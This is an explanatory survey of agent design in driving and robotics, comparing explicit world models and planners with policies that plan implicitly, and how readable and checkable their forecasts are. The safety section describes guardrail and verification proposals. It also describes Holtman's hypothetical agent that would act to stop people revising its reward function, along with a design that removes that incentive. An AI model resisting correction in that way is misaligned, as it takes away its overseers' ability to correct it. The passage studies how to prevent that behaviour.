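# Separate forecasting and planning versus policies that plan implicitly: reading and checking a model's picture of the future

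## Forecasting, planning and control: terms and four designs

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the software that steers an automated car or a program that plays a board game. To choose well, an agent usually needs an estimate of what will happen next. Engineers can build one component that makes this estimate and a second that uses it to pick the action. Or they can train a single neural network to go straight from observations to actions, in which case any estimate of the future is somewhere among the network's internal numbers. Several designs fall between these two. The choice of design affects performance and the amount of computing needed. It also affects oversight, because a person has to find the estimate before they can check it. Most of the research comes from game-playing agents, automated driving and robotics.

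### Forecast and control

Rhinehart's 2019 doctoral thesis in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, *Jointly Forecasting and Controlling Behavior by Learning from High-Dimensional Data*, defines forecasting as "estimating the set of possible outcomes of a system" and control as "producing actions that generate a single outcome". When a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, a forecast lists what the pedestrian may do (wait, step out at once, or hesitate and then step out), ideally with a probability for each. Control produces one particular action by the car, and one of those outcomes occurs.

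The same learned network can be used for forecasting or control. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what an expert did. It controls a car if the car executes its output, and it forecasts the expert if an engineer only compares that output with what the expert did next. Rhinehart therefore treats behaviour forecasting as a kind of imitation learning without the execution. A robotics survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, likewise distinguishes a predictive model from a policy or a planner by its output and how the system uses it, whatever the architecture.

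### Notation

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a), where the bar means "given", and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. Real agents seldom observe the full state. A camera shows where a pedestrian is standing but not whether she is about to walk, so in practice the policy works from a history of observations. "Situation" can refer to either the state or this history, which gives π(action | situation).

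A world model is a learned approximation of p(s′ | s, a). Running it forward several steps produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of events, and many rollouts approximate p(future | situation, action). Methods that learn or use such a model are called model-based. Model-free methods train the policy from experienced rewards without estimating the transition probabilities.

The policy and the world model together determine how likely any particular future is. For two steps, the probability is

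π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁),

and longer futures add more factors of the same kind. With a single agent, as Rhinehart notes, these two ingredients are enough to forecast as far ahead as one likes. In traffic they fall short, because one also needs an estimate of how everybody else will behave. Nor does the policy suffice without the world model. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that even someone with full access to a policy cannot compute directly whether the agent will turn left in five seconds, since that depends on states that have not occurred yet.

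Researchers use "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which one can query directly and roll out, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is part of a policy or learned representation and can't be queried as a standalone function. Implicit models are much harder to inspect because their predictions have to be extracted from the policy or representation, whereas an explicit model outputs them.

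### What a planner does

A planner chooses an action by comparing futures. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) divides the work as follows: the world model predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, and the planner determines how candidate action sequences are generated, evaluated and improved. In a common version, which Gao and colleagues write out, the planner looks for the sequence of H actions that maximises the expected value of

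r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴV(sₕ),

where each *r* is a predicted reward and V estimates everything that comes after the horizon H. Trying every sequence is out of the question, so planners sample. PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned model, draws a batch of action sequences, rolls each one out, keeps those with the highest predicted return, shifts its sampling towards them, and repeats. The agent then replans as new observations arrive. The cost can be steep: *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* puts it at thousands of world-model evaluations per decision in many existing systems.

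When forecasting and planning are separate, an inspector can check the predicted risks and the designers' penalties independently. Suppose the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of a collision if the car holds its speed and almost none if it brakes, and the designers have set a penalty of 100 points for a collision and 2 for braking. Holding speed then has an expected score of −10 and braking a score of about −2, so the planner brakes. A passenger who thinks the car brakes too readily can dispute the 10 per cent or the 100 points. The two complaints have different remedies, and a policy that outputs only "brake" does not separate them.

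In driving, "planning" covers more than this. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists three conventional levels: a route to the destination, a choice of behaviour, and a detailed motion the vehicle can physically carry out. Forecasts of other road users mainly affect the last two.

### Four designs

| Design | Input | Output | How the action comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecaster and planner | the situation, in some systems with a candidate action | a forecast, then a plan | a stated procedure compares forecast outcomes |
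| One learned distribution, searched | the situation and a goal | a probability for any whole trajectory, then a plan | a stated procedure searches for a probable trajectory that meets the goal |
| Joint generation | the situation and usually a task | a future and an action | one model generates both |
| Policy alone | the situation and usually a task | an action | the network computes it directly |

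With a separate forecaster and planner, an inspector can examine the predicted paths and their probabilities, as well as the candidate plans and their scores. The inspector can also test the forecaster on recorded drives with the planner switched off. This arrangement is usual in driving. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), most systems that combine prediction with planning use a "human leader" scheme, which forecasts what other road users will do and then fits the car's path around them. Because the forecast is made before the car chooses an action, it is p(future | situation) and isn't conditioned on that action. It therefore doesn't show how an oncoming driver would react if the car pulled out.

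In the searched design, the learned distribution also covers the agent's own movement. Rhinehart's deep imitative models, for example, learn how expert drivers move and then search for an expert-like path to a goal. An inspector can draw sample futures from the distribution, or sketch a trajectory by hand and get its probability. The inspector can therefore examine the options the planner didn't choose as well as the one it did. A low probability means that experts seldom drive that way in such a situation, so the manoeuvre could be dangerous or merely unusual.

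Joint generation puts a future beside every action. Driving models of this type output paths for the surrounding vehicles and for the car in one pass, and the "world action models" of robotics output predicted video or visual features along with motor commands. Formally the model represents p(future, action | situation), and probability theory allows two ways of splitting that up:

p(action | situation) × p(future | situation, action), or p(future | situation) × p(action | situation, future).

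On the first reading, the model picks an action and then predicts its consequence; on the second, it generates a future and then finds an action that leads to it. The outputs look the same in both cases, and would also look the same if the network computed the action and the future from shared features, with neither feeding into the other. An inspector therefore can't tell from these outputs what role the predicted future played in choosing the action. The inspector also can't see the options the system rejected, unless it generates futures for alternative actions too, as some systems do to rank them.

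A policy alone gives an inspector the least to read directly. It outputs action probabilities and often a value estimate, a single number for the reward still to come. Many robot policies output a block of several commands and execute some or all of them before computing the next block. This shows the robot's intended movement a few steps ahead, but nothing about the object it is reaching for, such as a cup. The rest is in the activations, the network's internal numbers, and to read those the inspector needs a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given concept. The activations may contain a good deal of information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the internal concepts of one game-playing policy as serving as a learned, implicit world model.

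Some well-known systems have features of more than one row. One is an early agent by Ha and Schmidhuber, which Oh uses as a teaching example. It has a vision module, a memory module that predicts the next compressed image, and a small controller. One can run the memory module forward and decode its predictions into pictures, much as with a separate forecaster. But the controller maps the current internal state of the other two modules to an action without comparing candidate futures, so the agent is a policy with a readable world model attached.

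### Two meanings of "joint"

The word "joint" causes much confusion in this literature because it can describe either how engineers train a system or what the system outputs.

Training together means that one error signal adjusts both the forecasting part and the acting part. The forecast can still be fully visible. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "serial" systems with distinct prediction and planning modules. The prediction module passes its forecast to the planning module through a differentiable interface, so planning errors can adjust the forecaster too. Such a system is trained end-to-end, but its modules still produce separate outputs.

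A model can also learn to forecast in training and then run without forecasting. Gao and colleagues describe GR-1, a robot model that learns to predict images and actions together but needs to predict only the actions once it is running. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) uses "joint prediction and planning" for systems that still take their input from a separate perception stage, so they are less integrated than the phrase may suggest. The survey describes them as more transparent than networks that go directly from raw sensor data to steering commands.

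Joint training may still make forecasts harder to interpret. Oh reports that it can give compact representations adapted to the behaviour at hand, whereas training in stages often improves stability and interpretability. A plausible reason is that a forecaster trained partly on the planner's errors can drift from paths that describe the traffic towards paths that help the planner. Its output then has a slightly different meaning, although the format is unchanged.

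The title of Rhinehart's thesis uses "jointly" in another sense, to mean that forecasting and planning should fit together in one framework. He calls the division between prediction teams and planning teams at driving companies a "false dichotomy" because, he argues, informing control is one of the main purposes of forecasting. His final models still keep an explicit forecast and an explicit planner.

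### Implicit and explicit planning

In the chapter on "implicitly-planned control", Rhinehart's thesis starts from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and adds a decoder trained to reconstruct the next few observations from that state. The training loss becomes L + λR, where L is the ordinary task loss, R is the decoder's error and λ is a weight. The decoder does not directly govern the agent's actions, but training with it pushes the internal state to include information about the future. Average returns on simulated swimming, hopping and walking bodies rose by roughly 6 to 15 per cent over the same method without the decoder. Rhinehart objected that the predictions were generally not interpretable and the planning stayed implicit, which together "make it difficult to interrogate and validate the model's understanding of the future". The following chapter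 turns to explicit planning for that reason.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) already described earlier networks as learning to plan "implicitly" through model-free training alone, usually with an architecture that copies the structure of a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues instead trained a fairly generic recurrent network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), without that special structure, so they had to decide what counts as planning. They preferred to define it by its effects, whereas many definitions require an explicit look-ahead with a model. They looked for three kinds of behaviour: generalising to new situations, learning from little data, and doing better with extra time to compute.

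A survey by Moerland and co-authors, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has a category of "implicit model-based" methods, and Chung and colleagues cite that survey as the origin of their own three classes of agent:

- Explicit planners use a simulator or a world model to choose. Their main example is MuZero, which searches a tree of simulated moves and plays the one its search visited most.
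- Implicit planners have no learned world model and no planning algorithm, and still behave as if they planned. The DRC is the example.
- Non-planning agents lack the machinery and the behaviour. The example is IMPALA, a standard model-free method.

The scheme classifies agents as explicit by their machinery, but divides the rest into implicit planners and non-planners by their behaviour. Chung and colleagues define planning as interaction with a simulator or world model, so by their definition an implicit planner does not plan. Because the label "implicit planner" is based on an agent's performance, it is not evidence that the agent's activations contain a readable plan. Chung and colleagues expected the explicit agents' plans to be more informative about future actions than activations, and tested this on a box-pushing puzzle.

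### Readable, right and used

Much of the disagreement over these designs comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether a person can read the forecast, whether the forecast is right, and whether the action depends on it.

A forecast is readable when a person can tell from it which later events would contradict it. A set of predicted paths is readable in this sense, but a vector of several hundred unlabelled numbers is not, even if it encodes the same paths. A forecast is right if it matches what happens or, where it gives probabilities, if they are calibrated, meaning that things forecast at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten. The action depends on the forecast if changing the forecast would change the action.

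In systems that Gao and colleagues describe, a prediction can be readable, accurate or used to choose actions without being all three. UniPi generates a video of the task being done and then extracts the actions that would produce it. Anyone can watch the video, and the robot's actions follow from it, but it may show something physically unreachable. LeWorldModel uses its predictions to choose actions, but it plans in a compressed feature space and renders no images for a person to check. DINO-WM also plans over learned features, and adds a separately trained decoder that turns the predicted features into pictures. The pictures are readable and may well be accurate, but the planner never takes them as input, so the robot would act the same even if the decoder drew a cup in the wrong place.

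## The case for a separate forecast and an explicit planner

Supporters of a separate forecast want to work on it by itself. If the forecast is an output, engineers can read it, compare it with what happens later and retrain the forecaster when it is wrong. If the objective is an input to the planner, they can give the system a new task by changing the objective, without changing the forecaster. Rhinehart goes further in the introduction to his thesis and argues that a system can't be intelligent unless it reasons explicitly about the future. The engineering case doesn't depend on that claim, and agents such as the DRC, which has no explicit forecast but behaves as if it plans, are evidence against it.

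### What an action reveals about a forecast

An automated car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming driver, who will yield with probability p if the car turns. The car's designers score a completed turn at +1, a turn in front of a driver who doesn't yield at −C, and waiting at 0. The expected score of turning is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × C.

Suppose one version of the car forecasts p = 0.95 and has a penalty of C = 9. Turning is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. A second version forecasts p = 0.995 and has a penalty of C = 99, so turning is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, which is also 0.50, and both versions turn. Over 1,000 such turns, the first forecast implies 50 failures to yield and the second implies 5.

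Watching the cars in other conditions may not help tell them apart. If q is the forecast probability that the driver fails to yield, the score of turning is 1 − q(1 + C), and q(1 + C) equals 0.5 for both cars. On a wet evening both forecasters might double q, which would reduce the score to 0 for both cars. As long as the second car's q is always a tenth of the first's, the two behave alike at every junction. A policy network that output a value estimate with its action would give the same estimate for both cars.

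Counting actual failures shows whether drivers yield, but not what the car expected. Suppose 1,000 turns produce about 50 failures. If this is the first car, its forecast was right, and anyone who finds 50 failures too many should raise the penalty. If it is the second, its forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. With the penalty of 100 that its designers chose, each turn was worth 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4, so the car should have waited, and the forecaster needs retraining. An engineer who sees only the turns can't tell whether to raise the penalty or retrain the forecaster.

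Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that try to infer what people want from what they do. Both fields describe a decision maker by a reward function, a discount factor and a set of beliefs about what each action leads to. Observed behaviour doesn't determine all of these without further assumptions, which economists call the identification problem. One reason is that a policy has fewer free numbers than the description behind it. With ten states and two actions, a policy has 10, while Rawat and Rust's formula gives 211 for the reward function, discount factor and beliefs together.

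Randomness in the choices adds less information than one might hope, because in the standard model of noisy choice the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. That difference is 0.50 for both cars, so with a noise scale of one, both would turn about 62 per cent of the time. The two descriptions lead to different behaviour once the beliefs change. If an update gave both cars the forecast p = 0.95, the car with C = 9 would keep turning and the car with C = 99 would stop turning.

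Extra assumptions can solve the problem, and some of them are reasonable. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it). With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then recover what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction. This weakens the case for separate forecasts, since the designers of an AI system often know the reward because they wrote it. If C is known to be 9 and a network's value estimate for turning is 0.50, then p = 0.95.

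An engineer can also work out the forecast from behaviour alone if the policy accepts the penalty C as an input. The engineer raises C until the car stops turning, which would happen at C = 19 for the first forecast and C = 199 for the second. Under some conditions, researchers can recover a whole world model from a policy that pursues many stated goals.

Both methods assume that the agent is competent at maximising the stated reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of an agent's biases and mistakes. False beliefs count as mistakes here, not as a separate unknown. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward.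 The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. More observation can't help, because the theorem holds even when the policy is completely known.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such planners either. If you reverse both a sensible planner and its reward, the behaviour stays the same and the description hardly gets longer. The car may plan well with a reward for safe turns, but it is almost as simple to say that it plans as badly as possible with a reward for collisions. People easily choose between the two explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they do so using shared assumptions about what is reasonable, which can't be deduced from observation.

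A separate design supplies the missing assumptions because the designers write the objective and the search procedure, and the forecaster records its estimate. The theorem shows that watching a policy drive is not enough to determine its expectations. But it treats the policy only as a map from situations to actions, so it doesn't rule out finding those expectations by inspecting the network.

### Deep imitative models

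Rhinehart developed deep imitative models, first published as *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018), to combine the strengths of two existing methods, using driving as the example. A planner that uses a model of the car's dynamics can pursue any goal, but the model covers everything the car could physically do, including driving on the pavement, so the reward has to rule out every kind of bad driving. A policy that imitates an expert doesn't need such a reward, but it can only pursue the kinds of goal it was trained on.

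The method first learns a probability density q(s | φ) over expert trajectories. The trajectory s is a sequence of 40 positions on the ground, covering four seconds, and φ is what the car observes: a laser scan of its surroundings, its own recent positions and the state of the traffic light. The network builds a trajectory one position at a time. It extends the current motion at constant velocity, adds a learned correction, and then adds random noise whose spread it has also learned. Each step is invertible, so one can work back from any trajectory to the noise that would have produced it and calculate the trajectory's density exactly. Training raises the density of the trajectories the expert drove.

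The designers then write a goal likelihood p(G | s, φ), which scores how well a trajectory meets a goal G. This part involves no training. The goal can be a strict condition, such as ending inside a given polygon, or a softer preference, such as a bell curve around each of several waypoints. The designers can also multiply in a penalty for hazards. By Bayes' rule, the most probable expert trajectory given the goal is the one that maximises

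log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ).

Every plan gets two scores, one for how expert-like it is and one for how well it meets the goal. The planner searches for the plan with the highest sum by gradient ascent, starting from random noise and adjusting the noise until the sum stops rising. A simple feedback controller then steers and brakes to follow the plan, and the car replans as it drives.

Rhinehart tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator whose built-in autopilot served as the expert. The autopilot drove around one simulated town among 100 other vehicles for more than 900 episodes of 100 seconds each, producing about 61,000 training scenes. A test succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision. The table shows some of his results with other traffic on the road.

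| Method | Success, training town | Success, test town | Red-light violations, training town | Red-light violations, test town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative model, soft waypoint goals | 92% | 100% | 6.3% | 12% |
| Same, waypoints adjusted to the traffic light | 100% | 92% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Imitative model, region goals | 84% | 88% | 56% | 54% |
| Same, region adjusted to the traffic light | 92% | 92% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
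| Best earlier imitation policy (CILRS) | 92% | 66% | 27% | 64% |
| Imitation policy given the same inputs (CILS) | 17% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner with a dynamics model, no imitation | 64% | 48% | 72% | 54% |

The basic imitative model only equalled the best earlier policy in the training town but outperformed it in the test town. The comparison with CILRS isn't quite even, because the earlier policies worked from camera images and their red-light figures come from a setting without traffic, which probably makes them look better. CILS is a fairer comparison because it received the same laser scans and waypoints, although Rhinehart built this baseline himself. It drove well on straight roads but struggled at corners and spent about 12 per cent of its time off the road.

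Rhinehart also gave the planner bad goals, in ten episodes per town. When every waypoint was on the wrong side of the road, the car still reached its destination in all the episodes in the training town and 70 per cent of those in the test town. It spent 0.34 and 3.16 per cent of its time in the wrong lane. The density makes this possible because experts hardly ever drive on the wrong side, so a plan that did would score very badly. For this test he loosened the goal likelihood so that the density could outweigh it, which required knowing in advance that the goals were unreliable. When half the waypoints were decoys, scattered with a standard deviation of eight metres, success fell to 70 and 50 per cent. Decoys did the most harm at junctions, where some lay on roads an expert might well have taken.

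The pothole test gives some evidence that the planner's goals can change without retraining. The expert data contained no potholes. Rhinehart added simulated ones to the planner's cost map, and the number hit fell from 177 out of 230 to 10 in the training town and from 82 out of 154 to 35 in the test town. The car avoided them by driving nearer the centre line and sometimes crossing it, and these detours reduced its success rate from 100 to 90 per cent in the training town and from 100 to 70 per cent in the test town.

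Because the model scores every plan, engineers can also reject a plan before the car executes it. Rhinehart set a threshold from validation data and applied it to plans in 1,650 held-out scenes. The check accepted 89.4 per cent of plans that ended where the expert had gone, and 2.5 per cent of plans that ended at points moved two and a half metres off the road. A policy that outputs only the next steering command has no equivalent test of where the car will be in four seconds. The bad plans were fairly obvious, however, and a threshold that rejects about a tenth of plans ending at the expert's own destinations would often interrupt a real car.

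However, a deep imitative model wouldn't output the p of the yielding-driver example, because its density covers the car's own path. A high density for turning means that the expert tends to turn in such a situation. The expert may do so because of a confident forecast or a low regard for collisions, so the identification problem now applies to the expert instead of the car. The next chapter of the thesis addresses this with a joint forecast for all the vehicles in the scene. One can condition this forecast on a goal for one of the vehicles, but Rhinehart did not have a car execute the resulting plans.

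### Planning compared with direct policies

More recently, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled test of the claim about changing goals, comparing a planner with five model-free methods. All six learned from the same recorded movements, without rewards, in simple navigation tasks seen from above. The planner, called PLDM, encodes the current image and an image of the goal as vectors. It predicts how the current image's vector will change under many candidate action sequences and chooses the sequence that should bring it closest to the goal's vector. The model-free methods each train a policy, four of them to reach specified goals and the fifth, HILP, to move in any given direction through a learned space.

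With plenty of good data, the planner, PLDM, did worst at getting from one room to another through a door. It succeeded in 79.6 per cent of trials, while the policies succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent. Sobal and colleagues suspect that PLDM gains less from skilful demonstrations because it learns only what actions do, and it can learn that about as well from aimless movements as from purposeful ones.

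The ranking changed when the data got worse. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM reached almost 50 per cent, the best result at that size. When none of the recorded movements passed through the door, PLDM fell to 34 per cent and the four goal-reaching policies fell to between 8 and 26 per cent. HILP still scored 100 per cent, so a policy can cope with gaps in its data if its training gives it a suitable representation.

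The clearest evidence for an explicit planner came from unfamiliar mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on between 5 and 40 randomly generated layouts and tested it on others. Only PLDM reliably reached its goals, even after training on just five layouts, and the other methods did worse the more the test mazes differed from the training mazes. All six methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on a single fixed maze, so the others could handle the task itself. PLDM probably did better on new mazes because a push or a wall has the same effect in every maze, while the right way to turn at a given spot changes.

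Sobal and colleagues then changed the task to escaping from a pursuer. They adapted PLDM without retraining the model, by reversing the sign of the planning cost so that the planner maximised the distance it had been minimising. HILP could also attempt the new task, by reversing its direction of movement, but it did less well. The four goal-reaching policies had no way to represent a place to avoid.

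However, PLDM's planner took 13.4 seconds to run an episode of 200 steps, roughly a hundred times as long as one of the policies, which took 0.12 seconds. Sobal and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over from a moving dot to a physical robot.

Some evidence comes from robots. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which V-JEPA-2-AC, a planner of the same family as PLDM, beat direct policies such as Octo at handling objects when given images of intermediate goals. The paper's own experiments compare planners with one another, in simulation and on data from real robots. The best predictor for simulated navigation was trained on forecasts two steps ahead, while the best one for real manipulation was trained on six. The paper's combined design outperformed V-JEPA-2-AC.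 A fair comparison between planning and direct policies would therefore need both to be well tuned, and the result may vary with the task.

### Safety proposals that separate prediction from action

Some AI safety researchers want the same separation for much more capable systems, where a mistaken objective could do far more damage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to express uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

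One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for a separate agent. It estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a guardrail that forecast p = 0.95 for the oncoming driver would block the turn, and one that forecast 0.995 would allow it. The guardrail doesn't use the agent's value for a completed turn, so the unknown C no longer matters, but its protection depends on the forecast being right.

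An earlier paper from the same group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues, 2024), deals with the case where several forecasts are still plausible. It derives bounds on the probability of harm by searching for pessimistic hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well. If the evidence couldn't yet distinguish 0.95 from 0.995, a cautious guardrail would act on 0.95. With little data, however, almost any action is dangerous under some plausible hypothesis, so the guardrail would block many actions.

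*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification in that world model. If a policy has no explicit world model, the verifier has no model in which to check the policy's effects. Even with a world model, the guarantee applies to the real world only if the model is accurate enough. A proof that failures to yield stay below 1 per cent could be valid in a model with p = 0.995, but the bound would not hold on a road where p is 0.95.

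Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the separation differently. The agent learns as accurate a world model as it can, but plans in a copy that the designers have altered. One of his agents has an input terminal through which people can revise its reward function. An ordinary planner might predict that a revision would lower its score under the current reward, and so choose actions that prevent the revision. In the altered copy, the current reward function stays in force whatever happens at the terminal, so interfering with the terminal doesn't raise the planner's score. When people do revise the reward, the agent plans with the new one. Keeping the terminal working doesn't raise the score either, so someone else has to maintain it. The technique requires a model that designers can edit separately from the planning procedure.

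These proposals rest mainly on argument and mathematics, and the driving and maze experiments provide little evidence about whether they would work at the intended scale. A practical problem also remains, because anyone who obtains a good predictor could turn it into an agent by adding a planner.

### Latent forecasts and wrong objectives

Critics of the separate design can point out that many of its forecasts are no easier to read than a policy's activations. PLDM, like LeWorldModel, plans over vectors and renders no images. MuZero's model goes further, since it learns to predict rewards, values and moves and need not represent the board in any recognisable form. Terver and colleagues describe the models they study, which belong to the same family as PLDM, as deterministic. These models need less computation but can't represent several possible futures. Even a perfect picture drawn from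 such a forecast would show the oncoming driver either yielding or not yielding, without the 0.95 probability.

The objection is largely right about reading, but a latent world model still allows tests that a policy doesn't. One can give the model an action the agent would never choose and look at the predicted result. A policy can't be tested this way because it takes a situation as input, not a hypothetical action. Terver and colleagues test world models with a robot arm and a cup. They fix two action sequences by hand, in which the gripper either opens or closes and then moves up, and show what three models predict for each. A viewer can check whether the cup rises only when the gripper closes.

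Separating the forecast from the planner also lets engineers test a latent forecast that they can't read, by encoding what the camera sees a second later and measuring how far the prediction was from it. They get an error for each prediction and can notice when the errors grow. But the error is a distance between vectors, and a forecast with a small error could still leave out a pedestrian. To get a forecast that people can read, the designers have to make the model produce paths, pictures or probabilities, which takes more training and computation.

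The other objection is that a readable and accurate forecast does nothing to correct the planner's objective. In Rhinehart's own experiments, the planner without imitation, in the last row of the table, minimised an objective made up of distance to the waypoint, closeness to obstacles and jerky motion, with no term for traffic lights or lanes. On roads without other traffic, it reached its destination in 96 per cent of episodes in both towns, about as often as the imitative model, but its red-light violations were 78 and 73 per cent. Those violations are consistent with an accurate forecast, because the planner's objective did not penalise them.

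The objective mattered for the imitative model too. Its density was the same in every test, but red-light violations in the training town ranged from 6.3 per cent with soft waypoint goals to 56 per cent with region goals. A short rule that removed distant waypoints at a red light reduced the 56 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Extensive search can make a plan worse by finding actions that score well only because the forecast is wrong.

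Supporters can fairly reply that these faults were easy to find and fix, since someone could read the cost function, see that it lacked a term for traffic lights, and add one. That works only for things the forecast represents. The planner without imitation also drifted into oncoming traffic, and Rhinehart says this was partly because it couldn't detect lanes in the laser scans. A penalty for leaving the lane would have had no effect unless the system could also detect lanes.

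## The case for one policy that plans implicitly

Supporters of a single policy point out that a separate planner can respond only to what its forecast represents. If one network goes from camera images to steering, nobody has to decide in advance which facts about the road to represent. Training can also adjust every part of the network to reduce the mistakes that matter to driving. While driving, the trained network computes an action without searching through candidate futures.

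### What an interface leaves out

Suppose something pale is tumbling across a motorway lane. The forecaster passes the object's size and predicted path to the planner. Both are correct, and the car will hit the object unless it brakes. Half of such objects are empty bags, which carry no penalty if hit, and the other half are solid and carry a penalty of 50 points. Braking hard carries a penalty of 5, because the car behind may be too close. Given only the size and path, the planner does best to brake every time and score −5, since driving on has an expected score of −25. A policy that works from the camera image may recognise a bag by the way it crumples. If it always does, it brakes only for solid objects and scores −2.5 on average.

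The forecaster computes its forecast from the observations, so any rule that turns forecasts into actions is, together with the forecaster, a rule that turns observations into actions. The best policy that sees the observations is therefore at least as good as the best planner that sees only the forecast. Designers could add a field to the forecast for whether an object is solid, but they would then need another for a driver's wave and another for a football rolling out between parked cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has called the interface between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined.

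However, the argument is about the best possible policy, which training may not find. In experiments by Sobal and colleagues, most of the direct policies did worse than the planner when data were scarce, and all of them did in new mazes. An interface can even help a learner by removing details that don't matter, such as the colour of the bag.

### Errors that the planner cannot repair

An interface can also pass on false information. Suppose a detector reports an object only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. In poor light, a shape between two parked cars has a 40 per cent chance of being a child about to run out. The detector reports nothing, the forecaster predicts an empty road, and the planner holds its speed. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 2 for braking, holding speed has an expected penalty of 40, so the car should have braked. The camera image still contains the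 evidence, but the planner can't access it. A single network doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision halfway through, so its later layers can still respond to a faint shape.

Separate training can make this worse. A forecaster trained alone typically minimises its average error over all road users, so half a metre of error counts the same for a lorry far behind as for a cyclist beside the front wheel. Training the whole system on how well it drives would give more weight to errors about the cyclist.

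These are good arguments against hard thresholds and separate training, but weaker ones against having a forecast at all. A detector can report the 40 per cent, and the "serial" driving systems described earlier use planning errors to adjust the forecaster while keeping its output visible.

### The cost of planning on the road

In the maze experiments, the planner PLDM took 67 milliseconds per step, while a direct policy took 0.6 milliseconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour would travel almost a metre in the time PLDM took, and less than a centimetre in the time the direct policy took. PLDM was a small model that moved a dot. A planner that made thousands of predictions from camera images would need far more computation, although it could make many of them in parallel. While the planner searches, its forecast goes out of date. A cyclist who was beside the kerb when the search began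 may have pulled out by the time it ends.

Designers can move some of this computation into training. Guez and colleagues imagine a deep network that has learned from examples to copy a planner's decisions almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. A car company could run the slow search in a data centre and put only the fast copy in the car. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, describes a related technique called distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Waymo says its large "teacher" models are too big to run in a vehicle, so it distils them into smaller "student" models. Any such copy may fail in situations unlike those it learned from, where a planner could still search.

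### Training a policy to predict

Learning to forecast may help a policy drive better even if it doesn't use the forecast to choose its actions. *Predictive-State Decoders* (Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2017) introduced the observation-predicting decoder that Rhinehart's thesis later uses for implicitly planned control. The task loss L depends only on the network's outputs, so it shapes the internal state, hₜ, indirectly. For instance, if the network observes a pole's position but not its speed, L doesn't directly reward it for working out and remembering the speed.

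The decoder's loss acts on the state directly. It is

R = Σₜ ‖F(hₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, …)‖²,

where the *x* terms are the observations that actually came next, φ selects which statistics of them to predict, and F is the decoder. In most of the experiments φ left the observations unchanged and F was a linear map plus a constant. The decoder usually predicted between two and ten observations. The idea comes from a theory that defines a system's state by what it predicts: a state that is sufficient to predict all future observations contains everything the past can reveal about them.

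The largest gains came in imitation learning. In one task, a policy that could see positions but not speeds learned to balance a pole on a cart from an expert that could see both. Adding the decoder improved the results by 73 per cent with one common type of recurrent network and 42 per cent with another. The gains on simulated swimming and walking bodies were smaller but statistically significant. However, the method needs tuning. Rhinehart reports that in every domain, and for every number of predicted observations, some values of λ, the weight on the decoder's loss, made performance worse than using no decoder.

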